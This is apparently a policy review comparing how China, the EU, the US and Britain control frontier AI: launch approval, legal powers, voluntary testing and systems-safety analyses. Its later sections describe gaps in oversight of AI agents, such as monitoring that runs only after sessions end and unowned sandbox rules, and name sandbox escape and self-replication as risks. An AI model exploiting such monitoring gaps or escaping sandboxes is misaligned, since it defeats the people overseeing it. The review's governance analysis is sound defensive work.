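*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) similarly contrasts relatively stable European and Chinese frameworks with an American one still in dispute. Much of this is now out of date. The paper, dated October 2024, treats California's SB 1047 as pending, although Governor Newsom had vetoed it in September. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, days before most of them were due to apply.

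Their account of China has held up better. They described a system that looks centralised but leaves much of innovation and economic development to competing local governments. City-backed investors put money into Zhipu in 2025, which fits that description.

### China's power to hold back a launch

Of the four, only China requires officials to approve a public chatbot before it launches. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, calls its AI rules the "most extensive and burdensome" in the world. After the 2023 rules took effect, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up generative AI for industrial uses. These effects on companies are better evidence of control than the length of the rules.

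Sheehan also thinks that the regulators, who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, have learned a good deal from years of meeting with companies and reviewing test results. He argues that strict rules did not prevent Chinese developers from largely catching up with American ones, but he does not claim that the regulators' learning made Chinese AI safer. He says that the main aim of the 2023 rules was to control information.

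Others expect China to apply the same regulatory system to dangerous models. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that when a model like Anthropic's Mythos appears in China, Beijing can extend a filing system it has run since 2023, whereas Washington has relied on emergency measures. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese regulators have the legal authority and capacity to enforce their own version of the EU's Code of Practice, because they already enforce much more burdensome content rules.

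Both arguments assume that an office skilled at one kind of review could soon manage another. Such an office probably has enough authority, but expertise is harder to acquire. A content reviewer can sample a chatbot's answers, while a test of hacking ability needs simulated networks and specialists who can tell whether an attack would work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no body with both specialist knowledge of frontier risk and authority over it. Chinese institutes can assess models, but they appear to lack the links with biosecurity experts and the police needed for classified tests.

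The analysis also describes Chinese AI governance as deliberately fragmented, with agencies that check one another. This weakens the picture of a unified state that can simply pressure a company. However, Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC, so the CAC's warnings are likely to reach the leadership quickly.

The other objection to the Chinese system as a safety control is that the filing rules apply only once a developer offers a model to the public. The University of Turku describes a partial exception, a trial guideline that ten departments issued in April 2026. Under it, organisations that work on AI must set up ethics committees, and government departments arrange expert reviews of high-risk projects, including systems that can influence public opinion and systems that make autonomous decisions in safety-critical areas. A coding agent that a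 developer runs on its own servers might not fall into either category.

The party-state can also pressure a company before any launch, for example by keeping its founders in the country. But the known cases concern content, ownership and valuable technology. China therefore has the firmest control over which chatbots its public can use, but its control over dangerous abilities is still mostly potential.

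### The EU's wider legal powers

The argument that the EU controls more rests on how much its law covers. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and a proposal by Anthropic. It concluded that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law.

CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI that lists three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's heaviest duties would therefore apply to about eighteen models and the state laws to three. The count is based on estimates and covers only notable models. Chun and colleagues report that the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 was a compromise between camps that wanted 10^24 and 10^26.

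CSIS's comparison covers nine frameworks, none of them Chinese, so it does not show that the EU has the strongest system in the world. Wider coverage also does not necessarily mean stronger control. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model, but according to CSIS, European legislators never considered requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely, as SB 1047 would have done. The Commission could therefore order a withdrawal that the developer had not prepared for.

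Critics can also point out that the powers are largely untested and that most apply only once a model is on the market.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also criticizes the AI Act for largely letting companies assess themselves and for spreading the power to correct them over institutions that "do not yet exist in most member states". The criticism of self-assessment applies to frontier models. The point about missing institutions is largely out of date and hardly matters for these models, because the Commission supervises them itself.

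### What developers show to testers they trust

Few writers claim outright that officials learn more from voluntary testing than they would through compulsion. British ministers come close when they describe AISI's access to unreleased models as almost unique. Sheehan recommends that the United States expand CAISI's direct work with developers, and Asia Society sees no equivalent in China to the close integration between CAISI's testers and American laboratories.

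Nuclear security is the best example of cooperation that a government would find hard to obtain with a formal demand for documents. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, and the national laboratories have tested in a Top Secret environment whether Anthropic's models could help someone with nuclear and radiological weapons. The agency and Anthropic also developed classifiers that detect requests for such help, and they are sharing the method with other developers. This work needs both the government's classified knowledge and the developer's engineers.

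This is good evidence that developers will show a lot to testers they trust, but not that compulsion would reveal less. The CAC has compulsory powers but mostly asks about other subjects, and the AI Office has barely begun. No authority is known to have forced a developer to give access to a frontier model so it could test for the dangers that AISI and CAISI look for.

Testing bodies that rely on developers' voluntary cooperation also cannot block a release. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, and CSIS writes that "No authority could have compelled that decision" and that another company might have released the model. The Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 complicates this claim, but it barred only foreign nationals from access, so CSIS is right that no authority had a power designed to keep a model from the public.

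The testers need their own government's support as well as the developer's consent. According to Asia Society, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while the administration implemented its executive order. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, so the pause was short or incomplete.

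Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand the models are not the ones with the power to decide. It applies the term to the United States and China, but Britain has the same gap. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) proposes closing it with a British regulator with technical expertise and enforcement powers. It concedes that Britain has less influence over developers than the EU, which is a larger market.

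### Whether command and disclosure still describe the difference

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) keeps the old contrast between EU precaution, American innovation and Chinese state control. According to the University of Turku, Wenlong Li objected in 2026 that such categories miss conflicts within each country, changes over time and the gap between a law's text and its enforcement.

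The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the American states are moving towards the EU's approach. It also describes the June draft of the Great American AI Act as more onerous than the European law, because the draft required an independent assessment while the EU lets manufacturers declare their own products compliant. The comparison is uneven because self-declaration belongs to the EU's rules for high-risk products, and the Center acknowledges that general-purpose models are treated separately. For the most capable models, the EU's Code normally calls for outside evaluators, and the Commission can send its own. The June draft never became law, and Illinois's audits will test a company only against the company's own framework.

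China's draft export controls bring its methods closer to American ones. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* describes them as a veto that Beijing could use later and as a counterpart to Washington's controls. It argues that the order mainly protects competitiveness, and that foreigners stay dependent on the provider because access through a service remains unrestricted.

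One of the proposed bans does concern frontier risk directly. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists escape from sandboxes and self-replication among the abilities that would bring an AI system under the ban on exporting malicious cyber tools. China's filing standard has no test for either. However, the ban would apply to exports, so it would not stop a company from using such a system inside China.

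Compliance Week is only partly right that Beijing and Washington "now hold the same control point", the moment of release. The CAC reviews every qualifying chatbot before launch, mainly for content, while the Commerce Department acted once, three days after a launch, over a cyber risk. The two governments' means of control are more similar than in 2024, but their purposes still differ.

CSIS finds the same pattern among the Western frameworks, which agree more on how to govern a model than on which models and harms to cover. It attributes the agreement to people who worked on more than one framework. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired one of the working groups for the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code and the report on frontier AI that California commissioned after SB 1047 was vetoed. CSIS describes no such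 overlap with the officials who write Chinese rules.

A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* observes that China's "hands-on" and America's "hands-off" rules both continue the way each country already regulated the internet, and adds that China can show other governments which regulatory tools work, even if their goals differ. China's experience may not apply completely, because a model's banned answers are much easier to detect than its dangerous abilities.

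### Gaps in responsibility and feedback

Systems-safety researchers ask the more basic question of whether anyone can notice a hazard and act on it. Their early work on AI concerned ordinary systems. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted Leveson's hazard analysis and found, in one example, no feedback between the data scientist who prepared the training data and the analyst responsible for its effects. Later work turned to frontier models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains how to use a list of unsafe control actions to identify where a developer needs more monitoring or outside scrutiny.

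Carlucci and colleagues went furthest in applying this to a frontier developer's internal use of AI agents. Besides the four control actions with no named owner, they found three other weaknesses:

- Published documents name someone who can widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can narrow it.
- They say who enforces access limits and sandbox rules, but not who writes those rules or keeps them up to date.
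- Monitoring takes place after an agent's session has ended, so a warning may come after engineers have already accepted its code.

Safeguards can also weaken without any single failure. Staff grant exceptions, delete alerts that never find anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents write more code. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they weaken several safeguards at once. A published safety framework would not show this.

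Carlucci and colleagues therefore want regulators to collect operating figures, such as the time between an alert and an intervention or the number and age of exceptions to sandbox rules. Companies would publish summaries and give the full data to a designated auditor, possibly a national AI safety institute. AI law does not generally require such figures. The Commission could probably require them from a developer whose model is on the EU market, while AISI would have to rely on the developer's cooperation. The study does not confirm that any real developer has these weaknesses.

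*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) presents a list of prompts for finding the causes of a loss of control and applies it to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The paper considers only a simple control system and excludes cases with several AI agents or no single controller, so it doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents.

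None of these studies compares countries. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) models AI governance as a hierarchy of controllers, using registers of algorithms, but does not rank national systems. Asia Society comes closer by describing who has expertise and authority in Washington and Beijing, but it analyzes bureaucracies and does not trace particular hazards.

A real comparison could follow one hazard, such as an agent leaving its test environment, through all four systems and record who must notice it, who decides and who can act. The same team would have to draw all four control structures, so that differences between analysts were not mistaken for differences between jurisdictions. Even a careful comparison could mislead. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more likely people are to assume that a system that passes it is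 safe.
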